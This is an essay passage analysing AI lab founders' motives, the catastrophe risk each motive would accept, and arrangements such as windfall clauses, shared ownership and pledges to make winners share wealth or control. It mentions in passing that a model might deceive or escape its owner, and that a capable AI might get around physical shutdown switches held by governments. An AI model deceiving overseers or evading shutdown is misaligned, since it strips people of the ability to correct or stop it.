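If people who want command are more likely to compete for it, leaders can be very different from the group they came from. Imagine 1,000 people who could have founded an AI laboratory, of whom 100 strongly want command and 900 don't. If half of the first group try and succeed, but only 2% of the second, there will be 50 leaders who want command and 18 who don't. About 74% of the leaders would have a motive that only 10% of the original thousand had. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in willingness to compete gives a similar result. It would then be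 a mistake to infer from the leaders that anyone in their place would want the same things, or to assume that the leaders are like the rest of us.

Competition can select for other traits too. In 2015 few people took AGI seriously, so anyone who founded a laboratory to build it either believed in it unusually early or was unusually willing to gamble. Founders also need to think they would do better than others, and this requirement filters even people with excellent motives. Suppose ten careful people consider whether one more laboratory would make the world safer, when in fact it would make it more dangerous. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. That founder would be honest and well-meaning, but also the most mistaken person in the group. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's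 curse*.

Selection continues after a company is founded. Investors prefer people who want to grow the company, and a leader who hesitates may lose staff to one who doesn't. A leader who would happily give up control has many chances to do so over ten years, and the group we are studying includes only those who declined every one.

This applies to groups and can't establish any individual's motives, because some of the 18 are always among the leaders and look much like the 50. To tell them apart, we would need to see acts that are easy for someone with one motive and painful for someone with another, and that the person can't quietly undo later.

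| If a founder ... | it fits | it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| sells most of her shares once she is comfortable, but keeps working | a limited wish for safety, or a wish to steer | a bet on a very large payoff for herself |
| gives up her votes but keeps her shares | a bet on a very large payoff | a wish to steer or to rule |
| signs away all profit above a fixed sum, but keeps control | a wish to steer or to rule | a bet on a very large payoff for herself |
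| slows down as soon as she has proof that rivals have slowed | distrust of their restraint | a wish to win |
| lets people she didn't choose dismiss her | a wish to steer, with doubts about her own judgment | a wish to rule |
| merges her laboratory into a careful rival's and takes a junior post | distrust of careless competitors, or a wish to steer | a wish to rule or to get the credit |

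## How much danger would each motive accept?

Founders with different motives can behave alike for years, but they should act differently once going ahead might kill everyone. A founder who wants a comfortable old age has little reason to take that risk if a slower path would also provide one, but a founder who wants to own galaxies may see little value in the slower path.

The head of a laboratory might have to choose between launching a superintelligence now and an alternative, such as waiting or letting a rival go first. If she values a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0 and her own success at 1, and the chance of catastrophe is x, launching now is worth 1 − x to her on average.

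The alternative has its own chance of catastrophe, q. If it goes well, it is worth V to her, which is usually less than 1 because she would rather have won. On average the alternative is therefore worth (1 − q)V, and she prefers to launch when

1 − x > (1 − q)V

or, rearranged,

x < 1 − (1 − q)V

The right-hand side is her *acceptable risk*, the highest chance of catastrophe she would accept before choosing her alternative instead. It rises if the alternative looks more dangerous or less rewarding. If she were certain that the alternative would end in catastrophe, she would accept any risk short of certainty.

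### Four invented cases

The values of V and q below are only illustrations.

| What the person wants | V | q | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, which the slower path would also bring | 0.999 | 5% | 5.1% |
| To live until the benefits arrive, with a 20% chance of dying first | 0.8 | 5% | 24% |
| To stop a distrusted rival from winning | 0.5 | 30% | 65% |
| As many resources as possible, with a 1% share as the alternative | 0.01 | 5% | 99% |

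The person who wants comfort gains only a thousandth by winning, so she won't launch unless that's about as safe as the slower path. The person who might die waiting accepts far more danger, for much the same reason Bostrom gives for not waiting too long.

The distrustful person thinks the rival has a 30% chance of killing everyone by accident. He also thinks that even a safe victory for the rival would be half as good as his own, which is an enmity of 0.5 in the race model.

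The last person might face the same alternative as the first, one percent of the universe's resources. That would give the first person everything she wants, so she scores it at 0.999. The last person values resources linearly, so he scores it at 0.01.

An idealist would accept the same 99% danger if she believed that a future run by other people would contain only a hundredth as much good as hers. If she expects others to do nearly as much good as she would, her V is close to 1 and she is about as cautious as the person who wants comfort.

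A person who thinks life under a rival's rule is worth nothing has a V of 0 and an acceptable risk of 100%. If he thinks it would be worse than death, V is negative, and he would rather launch an AI that was certain to kill everyone than let the rival win.

### What would make the distrustful person cautious

Suppose inspectors prove that the rival is holding back until its AI is much safer, so that q falls from 30% to 5%. The distrustful person's acceptable risk falls only to about 53%, because he still expects the rival's success to be half as good as his own.

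Suppose instead that the rival remains careless but makes a binding commitment to share the outcome, which raises V to 0.999. His acceptable risk is then about 30%. With both the inspections and the commitment, it falls to 5.1%, the same as for the person who wants comfort. So if launching now carried a 20% risk, he would still race with either measure alone, but not with both.

He might also have an alternative in which nobody wins, such as an international ban. In the online discussion under *We're all in this together*, one commenter argues that most groups' utopias would be death or "a hellscape" for most other people. The commenter concludes that it is in nearly everyone's interest for countries to ban AGI, and that they should do so and keep improving life with other technologies. Another replies that the government of a country that obeyed the ban while others broke it could be deposed,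 so racing looks safer.

They disagree mostly about whether a ban would hold. Suppose a ban that held would have a V of 0.8 and a q of 5%, while a broken one would leave the rival to win as before. The distrustful person would accept a 24% danger if he were sure the ban would hold, and about 40% if he gave it a 60% chance of holding.

### How much danger is extra wealth worth?

These results depend heavily on V, and the values used for it so far are made up. For a society that wants AI to make it richer, economists can estimate V from how people trade money against risks to their lives.

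Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. After T years, everyone's consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Someone trying to maximise expected wellbeing should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

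Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is how fast that wellbeing rises as c increases, so v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v about 6. If growth g is 10% and the yearly danger δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and people should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

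How much richer that is depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones describes with a number γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Being dead scores 0, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above ū.

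With γ at 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. With γ at 3, the risk is 2%. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, already below today's v of 6, and they shouldn't use the AI at all. (Jones chose both figures for the danger purely as illustrations.)

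A society with linear wants would have a v of 1 however rich it became, so it would never stop while growth exceeded the yearly danger. If that danger were 1% a year, the society would have about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a danger that comes all at once, when people first use the AI. The highest danger worth accepting is then

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

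where U is the total wellbeing that people can expect over time, with later years counting for less. This is the formula for acceptable risk with q at 0 and the ratio of the two totals as V.

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. "Longer lives" in the table means that AI halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average.

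| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk because a person's wellbeing on Jones's scale is already 6 and can't rise above 7. Infinite consumption therefore adds only a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting later years, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1%.

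Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Jones uses a simpler example to show why. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that.

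The model also implies that people should become more cautious as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less to gain. With γ at 2 and growth at 10%, a person with average American consumption would accept a danger of up to 1.7% a year. A person who consumed ten times as much would have a v of 69 and accept only 0.14%. If founders and large investors wanted only more consumption from AI, they should be among the most cautious people. If they accept more danger than most people would, they must want something else, such as control or a longer life, or think the danger is small.

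There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of wellbeing formula, warns that one number in the formula describes how willing an ordinary person is to shift her spending between years and is also used to work out how much risk of extinction humanity should bear. People could easily be relaxed about shifting their spending but very cautious about extinction.

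Jones also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. His model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in a commentary on *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include pauses. Houlden's original code had an error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

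### Who estimates the danger, and who bears it

The formula for acceptable risk treats people's desires and beliefs as separate, but people who want to go ahead may persuade themselves that it is safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that money, a flattering self-image and the desire for power may blind AI developers to the risks. They base this on general research into motivated reasoning and haven't measured the effect in developers.

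Even a small bias could matter. Suppose a founder would accept a danger of up to 24%, and a fair reading of the evidence puts the danger at 30%. If his desire to launch leads him to read the same evidence as 20%, he'll go ahead and sincerely believe he has kept to his own limit. Asking him how much risk he would accept wouldn't reveal the problem, because his answer would be honest.

The formula also assumes that one person decides whether to launch. Most people at a laboratory have much less influence, and their choice resembles a small investor's. Take an engineer who wants comfort and, if the decision were hers, would refuse to launch anything with a danger above 5.1%. She thinks her employer's project has a 20% chance of killing everyone, but it will go ahead without her. If having the job raises the value of a good outcome from 0.999 to 1, she gains by staying as long as her own work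 adds less than 0.08 percentage points to the danger. Two hundred engineers could all reason this way while each adding 0.05 points, for a total of ten points.

So a laboratory can take a risk that almost none of its staff would choose, and someone who works there isn't necessarily reckless or greedy.

People outside the laboratory have no such choice. Suppose the danger of launching now is 40%. The distrustful person launches, because that is worth 0.6 to him and letting the rival win is worth 0.35. But for an outsider who would be equally happy with either winner, his decision lowers the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 60% without her agreement. Haggstrom writes as someone in her position when he says that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether Haggstrom survives.

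*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a way to work out how much more danger people accept when they think of their own survival rather than humanity's. It is worth waiting for safer AI only as long as a year of safety research removes more danger than a year of other threats adds. If those threats have a yearly chance h of destroying everything, and the danger from AI falls at a yearly rate r, the best time to launch is when the danger from AI has fallen to

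h / (h + r)

If r is 10% and the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes is 0.1%, the best time for humanity to launch is when the danger from AI has fallen to about 1%. A government that fears nuclear war may think its own yearly chance of destruction is much higher. If it puts that chance (h) at 1%, it will launch when the danger from AI is about 9%, which is more than 20 years earlier.

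### What each motive would do to a laboratory

Before leaders decide to launch, they have to choose how fast to work, what to hide, how much to spend on safety and how to treat competitors. The table shows how a person with a single motive would probably make these choices. It is based on reasoning from the earlier arguments because nobody has measured these differences.

| Main motive | Speed | Secrecy | Safety spending | Treatment of rivals |
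|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure income | content to go slowly if she has support in the meantime | little need for it | high, because winning adds little | happy to own their shares |
| Living until a cure | faster if old or ill | dislikes secrets that slow research | high if it soon lowers the danger | helps whoever is closest to success |
| Distrust of rivals' restraint | matches theirs | shows them how fast the laboratory is going | as much as the race allows | seeks an agreement that both sides can check |
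| Distrust of rivals' care | tries to stay ahead | shares safety methods but guards capabilities | high | offers help and asks for inspections |
| Distrust of rivals' ends | fast until something limits the winner's power | may hide even safety methods | enough to keep the AI obedient | tries to hold them back |
| A very large payoff | fast if being first brings most of the profit | guards trade secrets | stops when more would lower expected profit | competes, or merges for a good price |
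| Steering the future | can wait if the plan will survive the delay | open if she wants others to correct her | high, because a catastrophe ruins the plan | works with those who share her aims |
| Ruling | fast, because someone else's victory may be final | hides whom the AI obeys | high on control, low on protecting other people | tries to absorb or weaken them |

A large safety budget is weak evidence of motive, because nearly everyone on this list wants an AI that follows instructions, and a would-be ruler needs one most. The kind of research the budget funds is better evidence. Research that stops a model from deceiving its owner would appeal to all of them, but a would-be ruler has little use for research that stops the owner from misusing the model.

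Investors also have reason to pay for some safety work, because a model that harms customers or escapes its owner's control is bad for business. But precautions against extinction benefit the share price much less.

### When one person has several motives

Hardly anyone fits a single row. In the discussion under *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one commenter doubts that all of their own wants are either easily satisfied or purely altruistic. The commenter points out that wealth is worth having if money could still help satisfy even one want after AGI.

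A small desire of this kind can greatly increase the danger a person accepts. Suppose someone can truthfully say she mostly wants a quiet life, because comfort makes up 90% of what she wants from the future and owning as much of the universe as possible makes up the other 10%. If the alternative would almost completely satisfy her desire for comfort but give her only a 1% share of the universe, V is about 0.9. With q at 5%, her acceptable risk is about 14.5%, nearly three times that of someone who wants only comfort.

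Distrust is harder to deal with when it is mixed with a chance of gain. Suppose the distrustful person scores a rival's safe success at 0.5, taking off 0.3 because he fears what the rival would do and 0.2 because he would lose the profits and the glory. If the rival then proves that its aims are good and its AI is as safe as the slower path, he no longer has reason to take off the 0.3, and V rises to 0.8. He will still accept a danger of up to 24% to avoid losing the profits and the glory. If the danger is 15%, he goes ahead, although distrust was the reason he had always given and may have been the only one he had noticed.

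The prospect of gain may also increase the distrust. *Conveniently upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a game in which one player divided tokens between himself and a partner. The partner could accept a side payment for reducing the total. Players who could take more of their partner's tokens took more, and were also more likely to believe that the partner had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly.

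Later experiments cast doubt on this. Researchers who ran a slightly changed version of the game didn't find the bias. Others found no difference between the beliefs of players who had a reason to think badly of their opponents and those of neutral third parties. So we can't safely assume that a founder who profits from distrust has talked himself into it.

If it did happen, however, the effect could be large. Suppose a fair judge would put the rival's chance of catastrophe, q, at 10% and the value of its success, V, at 0.9, which gives an acceptable risk of 19%. If the founder exaggerates only the rival's carelessness and puts q at 30%, he will accept 37%. If he exaggerates only how bad its aims are and puts V at 0.5, he will accept 55%. With both exaggerations he will accept 65%, the same as the distrustful person in the table. He couldn't tell his exaggeration from sincere distrust, though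 someone with no stake in either laboratory might be able to.

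## What would lead each kind of actor to share or give up its position?

If a founder would accept a 65% risk of killing everyone rather than lose to a rival, it is because losing looks so bad to him. Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI try to make losing more bearable. If the winner had to share the money, or the losers kept some say over what the winner did, losing would look less bad to him and he would accept less risk to avoid it.

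Sharing money and sharing control are different things, and an actor can give up nearly all of one while keeping the other.

### A promise to give away extreme profits

Companies could promise now to give away part of any windfall they earn later. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose a contract that works like an income tax, with brackets based on the firm's yearly profit as a share of world output. The firm would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

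Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. If its profit equaled half of world output, it would owe about 44%.

A firm might sign early because the promise costs so little at that point. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning those $5 trillion a year. After discounting the future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave away in one year. (Discounting at exactly 10% gives roughly $1 billion, which hardly changes the argument.)

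The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts judge their decisions by what they could have known at the time. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth around $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The grant was still reasonable in 2005. By the same reasoning, a promise that will probably never cost the company anything is reasonable when the directors make it, even if it later proves expensive.

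Whether the promise is cheap depends on what the owner wants. An investor who wants to be rich would hardly notice losing 44% of an enormous fortune. For someone with linear preferences, nearly all the value of the shares lies in the outcomes where they produce such a fortune, so the promise could cost her almost half of what the shares are worth to her.

The clause would mostly help people who fear for their income. A firm can pay across borders, so the money could reach people whose own governments have no AI company to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a firm can agree to a clause without the political majority that a tax needs. They also want firms to owe small amounts as their profits approach windfall levels. These early payments would show that the firms meant to be bound and would reveal any faults in the contract before the sums became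 huge.

OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was probably the closest any leading laboratory has come to this kind of clause. The cap was much stricter, since the nonprofit would have received everything above it, and OpenAI dropped it when the company wanted more capital. A clause that takes at most half would deter fewer investors, but a firm that signed alone would still have to compete with firms that hadn't.

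### Could the promise make the race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to examine whether it would also make firms more careful.

In their version, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The firms may not like these causes much. *Donation enmity*, written here as d, is 0 if a firm would be just as happy for the causes to have the prize as to keep it, and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. Firms with enmity e then behave as if it had fallen to

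e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the firms pledge the whole prize, τ is 1 and the formula gives 0. No firm gains by overtaking another, so every firm chooses total safety.

Take two firms with enmity 0.5 and µ = 2, which sign before the race and learn each other's capabilities once it starts. The formulas give these results:

| Share of prize pledged | Danger if firms like the cause (d = 0.2) | Value to each firm | Danger if they like it less (d = 0.5) | Value to each firm |
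|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| half | 13% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.53 |
| all | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 |

Firms that like the cause well enough do best by pledging everything, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the lost profit. In this case, that holds up to a donation enmity of about 0.4. In more dangerous races, firms should accept causes they like much less. With five firms, µ = 1 and enmity 1, the danger without a clause is 83% and each firm's expected payoff is only about 0.03, so pledging to almost any cause is better for them than racing without a clause.

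In theory, a clause that firms sign before anyone has a clear lead can remove the danger completely and leave every firm better off. Firms can also sign later, when everyone knows who is ahead. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. If d is 0.2, pledging about 65% of the prize is enough for total safety and raises the leader's expected score from 0.4 to 0.87.

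These results depend on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. An early clause also brings full safety only if firms pledge the whole prize, far more than O'Keefe and colleagues ask for. Their brackets take about a tenth of a $5 trillion profit, and pledging a tenth would reduce the danger in the table only from 23% to 21%.

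A more serious problem is that the prize in the model can be divided and given away. Bova and colleagues write that it could be market share or economic power as well as profit, but a firm can't donate its founder's control over its AI. The founder who scores a rival's success at 0.5 takes off 0.3 for fear of what the rival would do and 0.2 for lost profits and glory. If the clause eliminated the 0.2 deduction, his enmity would still be 0.3. With two such firms and µ = 2, the danger would be about 14%.

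Bova and colleagues also asked whether firms would back out once they knew who was ahead. They found that firms usually wouldn't want to. Even the leader prefers the clause to having none, though it would like a weaker one. This is encouraging for the race itself, but a firm that has already won has had the benefit of everyone's caution and only has the payment left to make.

### Shares for everybody

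Under Bostrom's open global investment proposal, anyone could buy shares in the AI companies before it was clear which would win, so outsiders would own part of the winner. Investors from any one foreign country might be limited to 20% of a company. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

The plan appeals partly to powerful people's self-interest. A foreign minister or businessman with a large stake in an American AI lab would lose money if his country sabotaged it. American politicians and investors who owned shares would resist a government takeover.

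Suppose a rival government scores an American success at 0.5, with 0.2 of the loss coming from the income it would miss. It also puts the chance that the Americans cause a catastrophe at 30%. If shares replace half of the missing income, V rises to 0.6 and the government's acceptable risk falls only from 65% to 58%, so most of its distrust remains.

Bostrom expects no more than that at present. The United States could refuse to sell its most capable AI abroad, so a rival that owned many shares and trusted every promise about them might still continue its own project. He thinks shares might be enough to persuade a rival to stop racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

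He also argues that his plan is fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient of world wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. A project that all Americans owned equally, and nobody else owned, would be more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.96.

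But a Gini coefficient reduces a distribution to one number, which leaves out much of what matters here. If Americans owned the project equally, the best-off 1% of the world's people would hold about 24% of it. The richest 1% now own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably at least half of its shares. Someone who mainly fears that most people will get nothing might therefore prefer open investment, while someone who fears rule by a small elite might prefer the American project.

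The comparison also uses ownership of all the world's shares to estimate who would own AI companies, and ownership of those companies to estimate who would control them. Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much ownership and control can differ. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9% of the company at the offer price. Through a separate company, they also hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

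The listing widened ownership. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that some of the company's suppliers bought shares alongside the public, with Google paying about $10 billion and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. Bostrom's plan allows founders' shares to carry extra votes, but he would ideally like votes, as well as ownership, to be spread widely.

Critics object that the plan rewards the people who made a catastrophe more likely, a complaint Wei Dai made after he declined to invest in Anthropic. One reader of the proposal would accept it if governments made the companies spend most of the new money on safety research and also diluted or redistributed the existing owners' shares. Diluting or redistributing the shares would meet Dai's complaint but would also weaken the property rights that are supposed to reassure investors.

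Another reader suggested that a laboratory's first employees should take a fixed salary and no shares. Someone else asked why those employees would agree, since they usually have a say in such decisions. A few might agree to show that they weren't working for the money, but people who want a very large payoff would go to another laboratory.

### Giving up power if others do

A large owner might be willing to give up power, but not alone. In the same discussion, a reader proposed a contract under which each of the largest owners of AI companies would give up some power, but only if the others signed too.

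In the earlier example of two laboratories, slowing together is worth 4 to each and racing together is worth 2 to each. If both sign a contract to slow, A gets 4. If A signs and B refuses, the contract lapses and A gets 2, the same as if A had not signed. A therefore loses nothing by signing, even if it does not trust B.

A binding contract works even in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing while the other side slows is worth 5, because under the contract either both sides slow or neither does. A purely greedy founder could sign, and even someone who wanted to rule might sign if he expected to lose the race.

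An actor who expects to win the AI race is the hardest to persuade to share control. Suppose he values his own victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5, shared control at 0.8 and catastrophe at 0. If he ignores the danger, he agrees to share only if his chance of winning is below 60%. If he believes that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and sharing control only 5%, he agrees as long as his chance is below 90%. Evidence of danger can therefore persuade a front-runner who would otherwise refuse.

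Deciding who has to sign is also hard. If the contract needs every owner, the last one to sign can hold out for better terms, but if it doesn't, an owner can stay out and race while the others keep their word. The pacing pledges of 2026 were also conditional in spirit, but they did not bind the laboratories to slow down together.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

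Withdrawing from the race would mean giving up much more than money. In the race model, it would also remove the danger if only two teams were competing. But OpenAI promised to withdraw only in favour of a project it considered safe and well-intentioned. In the model, teams that regard each other that way have little reason to cut corners on safety, so the promise applies to the races where it is least needed.

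OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a qualifying rival could still matter to a founder who wants the credit for building AGI. Even if he trusted a rival completely, he might want to beat it, and the promise would oblige him to help it instead. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and a founder who wants to keep going has an incentive to find fault with the rival's values. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have stepped aside for anyone. Bostrom lists such commitments among the complications for an AI company that wants to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI now does.

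OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a more lasting attempt to put someone other than the investors in charge. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion of shares in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

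The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though the restructuring took effect only in October. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also notes that much of the wealth is on paper rather than in cash available for grants. The foundation has since hired more staff and described more of its plans, including disease research and work on the harms of AI.

The OpenAI foundation's control over the company is harder to judge than its wealth. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all but one of the foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, and that one more would leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to advance the mission and commercial success together and to avoid fragmented governance. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asks whether the foundation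 is independent or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

If the same people run the charity and the business, the charity can easily learn what the business is doing, but fewer of its people would be comfortable stopping it. The charity would best show its independence by blocking a release that the business badly wanted.

### What founders have pledged

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had individually pledged shares too. He had warned that extreme concentrations of wealth could break society.

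*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' shares at about $99 billion before the listing. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $141 billion. Giving away the pledged 80% would leave each founder with around $4 billion. A founder with limited wants could do that and lose nothing that mattered to them, while one with linear preferences would lose four fifths of what they valued. If the founders keep the pledge, it is therefore reasonable evidence that they are not betting on a very large personal payoff.

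Sataua reports that Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. A sincere donor might want to keep her pledge revocable because she doesn't yet know which causes will need the money, but she could also transfer the shares irrevocably to a charitable fund and choose the causes later.

The pledge leaves the founders' control intact. Their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own and won't be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so they could give away every pledged share and still win every general shareholder vote. They would probably also gain influence elsewhere, since someone has to decide where more than $100 billion in donations goes.

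Amodei wrote that the people leading the AI boom ought to be ready to part with "both their wealth and their power", in a passage that cyanbane quotes in *soup of numbers and operations*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said in February that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was becoming concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Anthropic's founders have given up some control. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic intends it to have five independent trustees. This limits the founders' power because the board can dismiss the chief executive. The strength of that limit depends on who chooses the trustees and who can change the rules.

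Altman's decision to run OpenAI without taking any shares was similar to what the Anthropic founders did. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake*, he now says he should have followed Greg Brockman's advice to take some. In another interview, he called going without shares a "big trust-destroying thing". He may be right that it didn't reassure people, because they start wondering what else a powerful man wants when he asks for no money.

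### A stake for the public

People who don't own shares would be less anxious about AI if part of the profits already belonged to them. A government could set up a public wealth fund, which owns shares on behalf of citizens and pays them a dividend or spends the income on services. In 2025 Bostrom suggested that states, pension funds and perhaps even a body run by the United Nations should own part of the AI companies. *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (The American Bazaar, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was exploring whether to give the United States government 5% of the company.

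At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. It couldn't pay for an income guarantee. Giving every American $10,000 a year would cost about $3.4 trillion, and the stake would bring in that much only if OpenAI paid its shareholders around $69 trillion a year, more than half of what the world now produces. A guarantee would need taxes on the whole AI economy, like the 30% tax in Chen's example, or much larger stakes in many companies.

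Even a small public stake could be worth having because its value would grow with the company. If AI were less profitable than hoped, the public would receive little but would also need less, since most people would still have jobs.

Such a gift might also benefit the company. Bostrom warns that a laboratory with huge profits and few employees would tempt a government to seize it, and that giving more people a financial stake would make seizure less likely. A founder who wanted to keep control might therefore give up 5% to protect the rest. The government would lose money on its shares if it halted a dangerous model, though it would lose tax revenue even if it owned no shares.

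A national fund also leaves out most of humanity. A worker in Kenya whose job goes to an American AI system would get nothing from a fund that pays only Americans. Somebody would have to extend the fund to her, and no single body can receive a stake on behalf of everyone.

### Who could make a winner keep its word?

These arrangements differ in what they would take from a successful laboratory, and in who could insist on it:

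| Arrangement | Money given up | Control given up | Who could insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | a rising share of extreme profits | none | courts |
| Open global investment | the profits on the shares that others buy | as much as the votes on those shares allow | courts, other shareholders and their governments |
| Conditional contract | whatever the owners agree | whatever the owners agree | courts and the other owners |
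| Promise to step aside | probably a great deal | most of it | the laboratory's own directors |
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth | none | nobody while it is revocable |
| Public stake | 5%, in the proposal OpenAI discussed | little or none | the government that holds it |

Courts depend on a state that can enforce their rulings. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a firm might ignore its obligations, and that the clause probably can't solve this alone. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Someone who commanded a superintelligence could refuse to pay a bill for $488 billion.

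The laboratory's staff can also pressure its leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to quit. A workforce could instead use that threat to make a leader keep a promise. The threat works only while the company needs employees, so it weakens as AI takes over their jobs.

Bostrom suggests fitting a laboratory's data centres with physical switches that would let foreign governments jointly shut them down. Several countries would hold digital keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but no single country could. This might reassure a government that distrusts the winner's aims, because it wouldn't have to rely on the winner's goodwill. But the host country would have to allow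 the switches, and the countries holding keys would have to withhold approval before a capable AI found a way around the switches.

Another solution is to hand over wealth or control early. A founder who has promised to give away her shares can break the promise by doing nothing, but if a charity already owns them, she would have to take them back. Similarly, a founder who plans to give up her voting majority once the dangerous period is over could set a date for doing so now and let someone else decide whether to extend it. She might reasonably worry that investors would then take over and push for profit, but she could give the votes to independent trustees instead.
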